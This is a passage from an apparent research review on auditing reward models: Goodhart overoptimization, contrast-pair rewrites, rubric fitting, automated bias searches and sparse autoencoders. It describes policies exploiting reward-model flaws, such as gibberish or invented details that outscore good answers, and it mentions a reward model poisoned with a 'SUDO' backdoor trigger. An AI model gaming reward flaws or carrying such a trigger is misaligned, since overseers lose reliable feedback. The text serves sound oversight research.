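This is a special case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used to interpret their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If value and error both have a variance of 1, a text with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. When the reward model is less accurate, error makes up more of a high score. If the error has a variance of 4, for example, the same text has an expected value of only 0.8 and an expected error of 3.2.

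In this model, high scores exaggerate a text's value, but a higher score always implies a higher expected value, so the top-scoring texts are still a reasonable guide to quality. With real reward models, quality eventually declines while the score keeps rising, as in the curve that Lambert describes. Normal, independent errors can't produce this decline. Gao and colleagues measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges and optimizing against smaller reward models trained on its choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

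One possible cause is that errors are occasionally enormous. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but in a heavy-tailed one they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Suppose V is still normal with a variance of 1, but the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The probability that V exceeds 20 is less than 10^−88, while the probability that the error exceeds 20 is 1 in 8,000. Practically every text that scores above 20 therefore does so because of a large error rather than because it is extraordinarily good.

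Because the error does nearly all the work, the text's value hardly matters for reaching such a score. In this example, texts that score above 20 have an average value of about 0.15, and texts that score above 100 about 0.03, where 0 is the average for all texts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value and the two are independent, then the expected value of texts above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

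To check whether real reward models look like this, they also had two open models score tens of thousands of random strings and Llama responses. The score distributions were mostly consistent with light tails, though one was ambiguous. Both models are now old, and sampling can miss the rarest cases. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 shows that a newer model's scores can go far beyond the normal range. But it doesn't show whether the errors have light or heavy tails, because that depends on how often such strings would turn up, and they almost never would.

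Light-tailed errors wouldn't guarantee that the top scores can be trusted either, because errors are probably not independent of value. Suppose texts of middling value have large errors and all others have none. Even if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the highest scores will go to middling texts. Independence is therefore a favorable assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says it assumes independence because it was more interesting to show that optimization can fail even when error and value are independent.

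The lists from the website comparison probably show this effect. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first among about 7,500 items, but one of the others ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, first. Either model is unlikely to consistently score underwear or popular science above everything else. With thousands of items, the one ranked first can easily be the one whose score has the largest error.

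### Finding errors and judging typical behavior

Because errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring texts, an auditor will find far more mistakes by reading ten of those than by reading ten random ones. If the error variance is 4, a text chosen at random has an average error of 0, while a text with a score of 4 has an average error of 3.2.

The same property misleads an overseer who wants to know how the reward model usually behaves. In the heavy-tailed example, half of all errors lie between 1.1 and 1.6, a narrow range compared with the differences in value between texts, so the reward model would rank most pairs of ordinary responses correctly. But its very highest-scoring texts would be no better than average, and an overseer who saw only those would conclude that the reward model was worthless. The Skywork model behaves somewhat like this. It leads a demanding benchmark but gives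 gibberish more than twice the score of a good answer.

Reward models learn from comparisons between full responses, and chatbots rarely answer in a single word. Christian and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models would mostly begin their answers to the same question with common words such as "The" and "A". The score for a lone "freedom" is therefore an extrapolation from quite different texts. The researchers acknowledge that it's unclear how these preferences carry over to training. The longer strings showed some of the same patterns, but those came from one small model. One-word answers are probably more useful for comparing reward models with each other than for predicting how any of them will score a page of advice.

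Longer optimized strings are closer to real responses in length but harder to learn from. An overseer could check and fix a reward model's tendency to give high scores to text without punctuation, but would learn from a string of fragments in several languages only that the model has a fault somewhere. Such strings may also matter little for training, because a policy that starts with sensible text may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues found one high-scoring string so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would raise a policy's average score by less than 0.03, while the KL penalty, with β at 0.1, would subtract 1.3 points.

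An auditor can avoid much of this by looking for extremes among the starting model's own responses. The auditor could sample 1,000 responses to each of many prompts and read a few from the top, middle and bottom of the scores. The texts would be readable, and training would be about to make the top ones more common, so they cover the part of the scale that matters in the argument from *Chasing the Tail*. The middle would show how the reward model treats ordinary responses. However, this method would mostly miss rarer faults, like those that Bukharin and colleagues had to train a policy to find.

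The highest-scoring texts may also all exploit the same weakness, so an auditor who reads only those texts may miss others. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 of their responses made the repaired reward model less useful for training, and they suspect the responses were too similar. Sorting by score within each prompt helps a little and also avoids comparing raw scores across prompts.

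Even with a varied and readable list, the overseer can only guess what caused the high scores, because top responses that share one feature, such as quotations, may share others too. The bold "LOVE" is easier to interpret because the reward model also scored the same word without bold.

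## Showing pairs of texts that differ in one respect

A contrast pair is two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single respect, such as the word "LOVE" with and without bold type. The overseer sees what changed and how much the score changed with it. As with the pair that isolated the quotation, the overseer doesn't need a full list of features or candidate objectives, so contrast pairs lose less of their usefulness than other chosen examples do when the behaviors are texts. But it is hard to change only one thing in a text.

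### Two paths from the same starting point

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) applies the idea to reward functions learned from behavior. Each explanation shows two short paths that start in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. One is the path the agent took, and the other, the counterfactual, is a path it could have taken. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight earns 4 and a car that swerves toward the other lane earns 2, so a viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving.

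Most alternatives would teach a viewer little. The researchers therefore rate each pair by a weighted sum of six criteria, which they adapted from research on explanation:

| Criterion | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards |
| Proximity | Paths with similar states and actions |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | Starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
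| Realisticness | Alternatives with a high reward, which a trained policy is more likely to produce |
| Sparsity | Short paths |

To find good pairs, they adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play board games. From a state in the original episode, the program tries an action, continues with random actions until the path ends, and rates the resulting pair. After ten trials, it commits to the most promising action and repeats the process from there. It runs this search from every state in the original episode and keeps the best pair.

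The test used a simulated burning building, a grid where a player rescues people and fights the fire. A small neural network stood in for the human viewer. It received 46 hand-coded features of each path, learned from 800 pairs, and then predicted the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the true rewards at 0.60 or less. The network learned much more from the tree search's pairs than from random pairs. It also learned more from them than from pairs made by a simpler method, which departs from the original path a few times and then follows the policy.

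Wehner and colleagues did not test people. The network learned most when the search put a high weight on validity, and the weight on sparsity hardly mattered. But they point out that people can draw inferences about only a few features at once. An overseer also reads ten pairs instead of 800 and has to notice the relevant features without help.

### Rewriting a response along fifteen attributes

A program can list an agent's possible actions, but random changes to a text mostly produce nonsense. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write the alternatives instead. They started with two responses that a reward model had already compared and a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in each response and then rewrote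 the response around them, making the higher-scoring response worse and the lower-scoring one better. This gave 30 rewrites per comparison.

The researchers call a rewrite that flips the reward model's preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score, but it still scored higher than the other answer. Making it encourage cheating lowered its score below the other answer's. The researchers measure the reward model's overall sensitivity to an attribute by the share of comparisons in which rewriting along that attribute flips the preference.

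They applied this to three public datasets and three reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contain human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third contains detailed ratings. On the harmlessness data, one model was especially sensitive to making the preferred response more harmful. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset, so the method had detected a real difference between the models.

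It also revealed a fault nobody had been looking for. When GPT-4o rewrote a reply such as "What do you mean?" to be less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell". The researchers collected 110 such pairs, which are easy to interpret because the two replies differ by only two words. The three small models preferred the rude version 51 to 75 percent of the time, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30 and 15 percent of the time.

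Flip rates are a crude measure because they also depend on how close the original comparison was. If removing a quotation lowers a response's score by 2 points, it flips a comparison that the response had won by 1 point but not one that it had won by 3. *DynaCF* (2026) addresses this by combining flips with the size of the change in the score difference.

This was an early study, and its main models were small even for 2024. It supplied the fixed-list method that He and colleagues later outperformed. Other researchers have since automated the search for attributes or used measured biases to edit reward models directly.

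In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) also showed contrast pairs to people, which helps an auditor decide whether a reward model's dependence on a feature is wanted. Each pair exaggerated one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models tested preferred the list-formatted version 89.5 percent of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, since the reward models among those tested disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of these pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

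### When a rewrite changes too much

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give an example of a misleading contrast pair. They measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. They told GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else. The new version began "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and scored −5.6. An overseer who looked only at the scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

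Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the review began "It was great to see" and still scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing them gives the correct difference, 0. As the researchers added typos to more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

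For several leading reward models of the time, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore come from other differences between long and short responses.

The proof that double rewriting works assumes that accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, and that the score has the form

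r = (part that depends on the attribute and on what the rewrite never touches) + (part that depends on the accidental changes).

For example, the score doesn't have this form if typos lower it more in positive reviews than in negative ones. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average over many pairs, so an overseer who reads ten pairs needs each of them to be sound.

Jiang and colleagues make no such correction, and they worsen the problem by instructing GPT-4o to make the rewritten response better or worse than the other response overall, as well as on the chosen attribute. A flip that they attribute to clarity may therefore have another cause.

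He and colleagues tried to keep edits small by first having a language model quote the words in each response that show the feature. Two language models then gave the edits average marks above 9 out of 10, although one of them had also written the edits. An edit can still change more than the intended feature. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the feature is answering directly before giving context. Adding "cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled reply raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, but the reply had suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also added a correct statement. In the opposite test, moving a correct answer from the start of a response to later in it lowered the score only from 7.1 to 5.8. Much of the first gain may therefore have come from correctness.

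Even when two texts differ in only one respect, an auditor needs a control, because a model may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Without the paraphrases, the gender results would have suggested a bias that the experiment didn't support. The study tested a language model's answers, but an auditor can apply the same control to a reward model by measuring how far the score moves after a paraphrase that changes about as many words.

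*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language-model judges, concludes that the checks don't have to eliminate every unintended change, as long as those that remain have a small effect compared with the intended one. Someone can compare the texts word by word for the ten pairs an overseer will read.

With agents, a program can sometimes make the change exactly. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk and inserted a single faulty step into correct runs. A language-model judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with four types of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because these faults left the reply unchanged and the judge received the same text for both. Only the comparison with the correct runs shows that the judge was guessing. When told to check each step, the same model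 flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 correct runs.

### Choosing ten pairs

Jiang and colleagues produce 30 rewrites for a single comparison, so ten pairs show only a third of them. To select typical comparisons, they rank the 15 attributes in each comparison by how much rewriting along each one changes the score, then keep the comparison whose ranking best matches the reward model's overall ranking.

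They also select examples that are typical of two models at once. In one example, both models preferred a reply that avoided giving out private information about a phone number. One model's preference flipped when GPT-4o rewrote the reply to be less polite or less assertive, among other changes. The other model's preference stayed the same after those changes but flipped when the rewrite handled private information badly. The original comparison could not have shown this difference, because both models made the same choice.

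A typical example may still be a poor use of the overseer's time if it shows what the overseer already expects. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every method of explanation contains a model of the learner, even if no one has written it down. Selecting typical examples assumes a learner who will generalize correctly from them. Wehner and colleagues come closer to an explicit model by proposing to try different weights on their six criteria and keep those that teach a particular viewer most. Their experiment used 30 sets of weights with 800 training pairs each, far more than a person could read.

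Nobody seems to have used an observer model to select contrast pairs of texts, although most of the necessary parts exist. Lee and colleagues choose robot demonstrations based on what a person would expect to see. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) chooses informative comparisons of texts, but the learner is the language model in training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to infer a probability distribution over reward weights from comparisons. This method could serve as a first observer model for text, but it assumes a known set of features and a learner who initially believes that no feature matters more than another.

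Without such a model, an auditor could still choose pairs that put limits on the size of an effect, as the two merges did for the car. For example, the reward model that scores accuracy and adds 2 points for a quotation gives 3 to a response with accuracy 1 and a quotation, and 2.5 to a response with accuracy 2.5 and no quotation. Removing the quotation from the first response reverses the preference, so a quotation can outweigh an accuracy gap of 1.5. A response with accuracy 0 and no quotation scores below the 2.5 response, and adding a quotation raises its score only to 2, so the preference stays the same. A quotation is therefore worth less than an accuracy gap of 2.5. An overseer could understand these limits as errors that a quotation does or doesn't make up for, without knowing what a point of reward means.

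The auditor could also ask the overseer to guess each result first, then use the remaining pairs to test features where the guesses were wrong. There is little evidence on how much people would learn this way. In the closest experiment, from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), people learned to tell bird species apart. Those who were shown which part of an image would have to change to make it the other species scored 79 percent on a later test, compared with 71 percent for those who got no explanation. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

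Each feature would take at least two pairs, and preferably a third on a different topic. Ten pairs would then cover about three features, so the auditor would already need a good idea of which three to show.

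## Describing what a reward model prefers in words

An auditor who knows that a reward model adds 2 points for a quotation can tell the overseer so in one sentence. The overseer can read it in a few seconds, and it applies to every prompt, whereas a contrast pair covers one prompt and leaves the overseer to guess how far the effect extends. This suggests giving the overseer a sentence for each important preference, or a whole rubric, with a pair or two to show what the words mean.

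*Auto-Rubric* (2025) makes a similar case for building reward models. A language-model judge can work from a rubric that anyone can read and edit, whereas nobody can read an ordinary reward model's preferences from its network weights. An auditor can leave the reward model unchanged and look for the rubric that best describes it. That description may be false because it generalizes about the reward model's behavior, while a contrast pair records something the model actually did.

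### Explaining choices with principles and labels

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from people's judgments and looks for a list that would let a language model reproduce them. Its program shows a language model one person's choice between two responses at a time and asks for principles that would explain it. It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and has a language model apply each of these to all the comparisons. It then keeps the principles that best predict people's choices, leaving out any that apply to less than a tenth of the comparisons.

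To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets. One principle was to choose the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In two of the datasets, it applied to 97 percent of comparisons and predicted 57 to 58 percent of the choices in those comparisons. Another principle, to choose the response with a numbered list, predicted 62 to 73 percent of choices where it applied, but it applied much less often.

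Length is one of the best-known biases of reward models too, along with flattery and overconfidence. Fein and colleagues found that all three persist in strong reward models, and also discovered a bias toward the styles of particular language models. But a description of people's choices, whether from this method or a sparse autoencoder, can't show which of these biases a given reward model has learned.

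Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, described the scores themselves. They used a dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text with 19 yes-or-no features. Two were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 were side effects such as eloquence. They then fitted the regression

r(x, y) = α(x) + β₁t₁(y) + β₂t₂(y) + … + error.

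Each t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α(x) is the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labeled features stay the same. For a small open reward model, the estimate for harmlessness was −0.85 points before training on the dataset and 2.09 after, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

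A regression can attribute reward to the wrong feature if the right one has no label. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a quotation and nothing for eloquence, but nobody labeled quotations. If 80 percent of eloquent responses contain a quotation and only 20 percent of other responses do, the regression will estimate that eloquence is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 points. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of choosing the side effects to label, and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

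### Searching for sentences that describe a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did without a fixed list of features and tested each description by editing texts. They call a property that someone can describe in words an attribute. To test attribute A, a language model rewrites responses so that they have A, changing as little else as possible. The researchers then compute two numbers:

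R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A.

The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in place of a person. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model prefers it (R(A) > 0) and the judge doesn't (J(A) < 0.5).

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories or Python debugging, because a reward model may have a preference on only one topic. Six open language models first respond to prompts on the topic. Another language model then reads several responses to the same prompt, together with their scores, and proposes attributes that the high-scoring ones share. Because a language model asked what good responses have in common tends to list virtues, the researchers reversed the scores and asked what the apparently low-scoring responses had in common. They also avoided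 mentioning reward-model biases, so that the language model wouldn't just name those it had seen in training.

After merging similar proposals, the program has 64 candidates. It measures R and J for each on a small batch of prompts and keeps the 16 or so that best combine a high R with a low J. A language model then writes four variations on each, and the program measures and selects again. After five rounds, about ten candidates remain.

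The researchers then validated the surviving descriptions on new prompts, using language models from three companies to make the edits. An accidental change, like the corrected typos in the film review, is less likely to mislead the auditor if all three models would have to make it. Finally, the researchers removed duplicates and descriptions of preferences that people wouldn't object to.

Five rounds of selection found more and stronger biases than a single round with the same total of 320 candidates. The researchers ran each version only once, so the advantage is plausible but not well established.

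### Triple spaces and invented details

Wang and colleagues applied the search to the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. It produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers tested these again on unseen prompts and confirmed 10 of them, meaning that the effects on the reward model and on the judge were both statistically significant with at least two of the three editors. Five of the 10 were:

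| Attribute | Topic | Reward difference (three editors) | Judge win rate (three editors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| A quotation from a named official, with no source | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
| A claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 |
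| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behavior | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 |

Ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" also raised the score, by about 0.9 points, but it didn't count as a bias because the judge favored neither version. Some of the confirmed biases are disputable, so a person still needs to review the results. For example, an overseer might want the advice about mental health even though the judge usually didn't favor it.

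The preference for triple spaces is the most surprising because nobody would have put it on a list of attributes to check. The search reached it in four steps:

| Round | Attribute | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

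One of the initial responses contained a typo, which led the language model to propose typing errors. The reward model penalized both typing errors and doubled words. These candidates probably survived because the judge strongly disfavored them, and selection considers both the reward model's score and the judge's. A variation that the reward model favored appeared only after that.

The quotations led to a more worrying discovery. In this topic, users ask about events that sound plausible but never happened, and a typical edit added an invented statement by an official to an honest admission of ignorance. The search had described the reward model's preference accurately but too narrowly. Wang and colleagues suspected this and wrote a broader attribute themselves: specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, although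 the judge preferred the version with false details only 15.6 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 points predicts that people would choose that version about 93 percent of the time.

A one-sentence description can also be too vague to identify what the reward model responds to. One description from the search was that, for TikTok ideas, the reward model prefers long paragraphs to short, punchy lines. Three language models edited texts to follow this description. One model's edits raised the score by 6.37 points, but the other two models' edits raised it by only 0.27 and 0.99. An overseer would need to see the edited texts to know which kind of long paragraph the reward model prefers, which is a good reason to attach examples to a description.

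### When the search misses a bias

To find out what the search might overlook, Wang and colleagues planted biases in an ordinary reward model. They changed its score by a fixed amount whenever a response had a certain attribute, such as opening with "Sure", using section headers or containing a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the planted attribute.

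It succeeded most often when many of the sampled responses had the attribute and many lacked it. If every response contains a list, or none does, the language model can't compare scores with and without one. Each setting had only ten trials, but the explanation is simple enough that the pattern probably holds more widely.

The language model also often proposed the "Sure" opening when noise almost hid the opening's effect on the scores. It seems to propose whatever varies among the responses, whether or not that explains the scores. The evidence for a proposal therefore has to come from the measurements that follow.

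The test covered only the initial proposals. Later rounds vary those proposals and can reach attributes that no sampled response has, such as triple spaces. But the search might never have reached triple spaces without that one typo. Wang and colleagues argue that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair for attributes that vary in ordinary responses, but the search could easily miss a fault such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct answer.

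### Fitting a whole rubric to a reward model

A list of biases leaves out everything a reward model is right to prefer, and how it trades one thing against another. Sodhi and colleagues tried to describe the whole reward model with a rubric. Their method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), looks for the rubric that minimizes

average of KL(P(A over B) from the reward model ‖ P(A over B) from a judge using the rubric).

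The judge stays the same, and only the rubric changes. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. A judge estimate of 50 percent adds 0.11 to the average. An estimate of 95 percent picks the same winner as the reward model but adds 0.26, because it is far too confident. The objective therefore favors rubrics that capture how strong each preference is as well as its direction.

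A second language model learns to write the rubrics by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps:

1. It writes a number of candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each one to a set of comparisons, and the program scores the rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. A training step makes high-scoring rubrics more probable.
4. The program reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the instructions for the next round.

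Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two chat reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

The rubric for the ordinary users' reward model ranked relevance and usable content first and accuracy lower. Concrete deliverables such as code and lists were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident, affirming tone, which the researchers regard as mild flattery. They warn that training on such a score could produce a policy that delivers exactly what people ask for but makes up more of the content.

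The rubric for the experts' reward model favored direct answers, care with facts and short refusals. It penalized invented specifics, lists of options and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. However, the two groups had seen different prompts and responses, so differences in taste don't fully explain the contrast between the rubrics.

The researchers also fitted a rubric to the reward model for web pages that had favored the page with broken buttons. The rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to usability and reliability. The description and the example work best together here, because the page alone might have been a fluke, and "less weight on reliability" would sound harmless to a reader who hadn't seen the page.

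On new comparisons from ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's preferences were about 76 percent accurate, compared with about 64 percent for rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in people's choices, which gives the rubric a cleaner pattern to match. If accuracy here means agreement with the reward model, as it does for their other results, the rubrics fitted to the reward model also had an advantage because they were tested against the same model.

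### Predicting a choice without naming its cause

ARGO and Inverse Constitutional AI both select text that helps a judge predict choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what caused the choices, and that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well.

He and colleagues found that, for one reward model, explanations written by GPT-4o and explanations from a fixed list of attributes each identified the higher-scoring response about 74.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o's explanations passed the editing test much more often, a difference an auditor would have missed by comparing the two methods on prediction alone.

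Preference data contain many misleading cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for surface patterns that separate right from wrong answers. On RewardBench 2, certain apologetic phrases typical of refusals predicted the label almost perfectly in the safety domain, and headers were a strong cue in factuality. A criterion such as "prefers apologetic refusals" could therefore agree with a reward model on nearly every safety question even if the reward model was responding to the danger in the request.

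Language models also tend to give sensible reasons for choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The paper finds that language models make similarly reasonable guesses and uses these guesses to learn people's preferences from fewer choices. This works because people usually do have sensible reasons. A reward model may well have a preference as arbitrary as alphabetical order, as it did with triple spaces, and a sensible guess would then hide the fault.

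An auditor can guard against this by treating each criterion in a rubric as a hypothesis and testing it by editing, as Wang and colleagues did with their attributes. A rubric with eight criteria would need eight such tests, few enough for a program to run.

### What the judge adds to the rubric

A judge given a rubric also relies on its own preferences, which may account for much of the agreement. On a dataset of ordinary human preferences, Findeis and colleagues found that a language model without a constitution already agreed with people so often that adding one brought no real improvement. To get a meaningful test, they reversed all the choices and generated constitutions from the reversed data. GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27 percent without a constitution to 66 percent with one, so the constitutions clearly conveyed some information about those choices. GPT-3.5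 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

Most reward models agree with ordinary opinion on most comparisons, so a judge might match one fairly well without a rubric. Sodhi and colleagues give no figure for that case, so it is hard to say how much of the 76 percent the rubric explains. The best rubrics also became less explicit as training went on. Early ones for the experts' reward model had elaborate rules, such as a cap on the overall score of any response with an invented citation. Later ones dropped most of the rules and weights, left the judge to weigh the criteria, and were more accurate. *PReMISE* (2026) also includes a prompt that tells the judge to use its own judgment in weighing the criteria. But much of what an overseer needs to know is how the reward model weighs one criterion against another. The fault in the ordinary users' reward model, for example, was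 that it valued deliverables more than accuracy.

Other experiments show how much a judge brings to a rubric:

- Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. The bias persisted with and without a rubric.
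- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges' scores shifted when researchers renumbered the levels of a rubric, even though the description of each level stayed the same.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. When its meaning seemed to depend on the raters' habits, or on the group of texts they had in mind, the language-model judges all erred in the same direction.

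ARGO selects a rubric based on how one particular judge applies it, but a human overseer may interpret the same words differently and expect the reward model to make different choices. An auditor could check this by having people predict the reward model's choices from the rubric.

In two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, with about 450 participants each, a program learned each person's preferences about moral dilemmas or films and stated them in words. Letting people correct these statements improved the program's predictions, which suggests that people can work with such descriptions. However, the participants were correcting statements about themselves, and an overseer has no such inside knowledge of a reward model.

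### One rubric for many contexts

A single rubric has to average over every kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics. It ranged from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive on 13 topics and negative on 7, and the average across topics was 0.07. A rubric fitted to all the topics together would probably leave out spacing or describe it as unimportant.

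The same can happen with ordinary features. Putting an answer in list form changed the Skywork model's score by 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide.

Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that one rubric per domain can be too coarse, for example when a domain includes both sales reports and legal documents. They propose combining shared criteria with a part that depends on the prompt. This would probably fit better, but it would give the overseer far more to read. Eight criteria for each of 20 topics would make 160, and the overseer would again have to choose which ones to look at.

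### The disagreements that remain

If the judge agrees with the reward model 76 percent of the time, they disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. Many of these are probably close calls. In some, the reward model may be right and the description too simple. But others may come from a preference that no criterion mentions. If that preference is rare, describing it would barely raise average agreement, so a search that maximizes the average could easily miss it. Suppose a reward model strongly favors a kind of worthless answer that appears in 1 of every 200 comparisons. A rubric that described this fault perfectly would raise agreement by at most half a percentage point, but a policy trained on the reward model's score could still learn to produce that answer all the time.

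The description's vocabulary may also be too small. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name the 15 most important dimensions on which chatbot responses differ. These dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation in the network's representation of the responses, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but a reward model could depend on any of it.

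An auditor can use the rubric to find the comparisons that the rubric fails to explain. The quantity that ARGO minimizes can be computed for a single comparison. If the reward model gives response A a 55 percent chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 45 percent, the comparison contributes 0.02. If the reward model gives it 99 percent and the judge gives it 5 percent, the comparison contributes 2.9. Sorting by this number puts the confident disagreements first, and the auditor could read the top ten alongside the rubric. Some would turn out to be the judge's mistakes. If others share an odd feature, the auditor would have a new candidate to test by editing. This method can only reveal features that occur in the comparisons and that the auditor can notice by reading.

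## Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's weights determine how it will score a feature, such as the lone "{" that some judges of math answers accepted, even if no text in the audit contains it. An auditor who could read the network might find that the score depends on such a feature before sampling any text that contains it.

In the extreme case, someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that makes a reward model reverse its preferences whenever a certain word appears in the prompt. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes experiments on a reward model that other researchers had poisoned in this way, with "SUDO" as the trigger. Ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so an auditor could read thousands of the model's choices without suspecting a backdoor.

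A network's internal activity is hard to interpret. At each layer, the network represents every token as a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. A property such as rudeness usually affects many of these numbers, each of which usually reflects many other properties too.

### Splitting a score into parts

To describe a hidden state h by a few entries from a large dictionary, a sparse autoencoder first computes an activation f for each entry. It then tries to rebuild h from these activations:

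f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each d is the direction in the space of hidden states that belongs to one entry. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activation, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each text with few entries. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Ideally, each entry, or latent feature, will then correspond to one recognizable thing, such as a quotation.

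Reward models suit this treatment because their last step is usually linear: the score is w · h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. Putting ĥ in place of h gives

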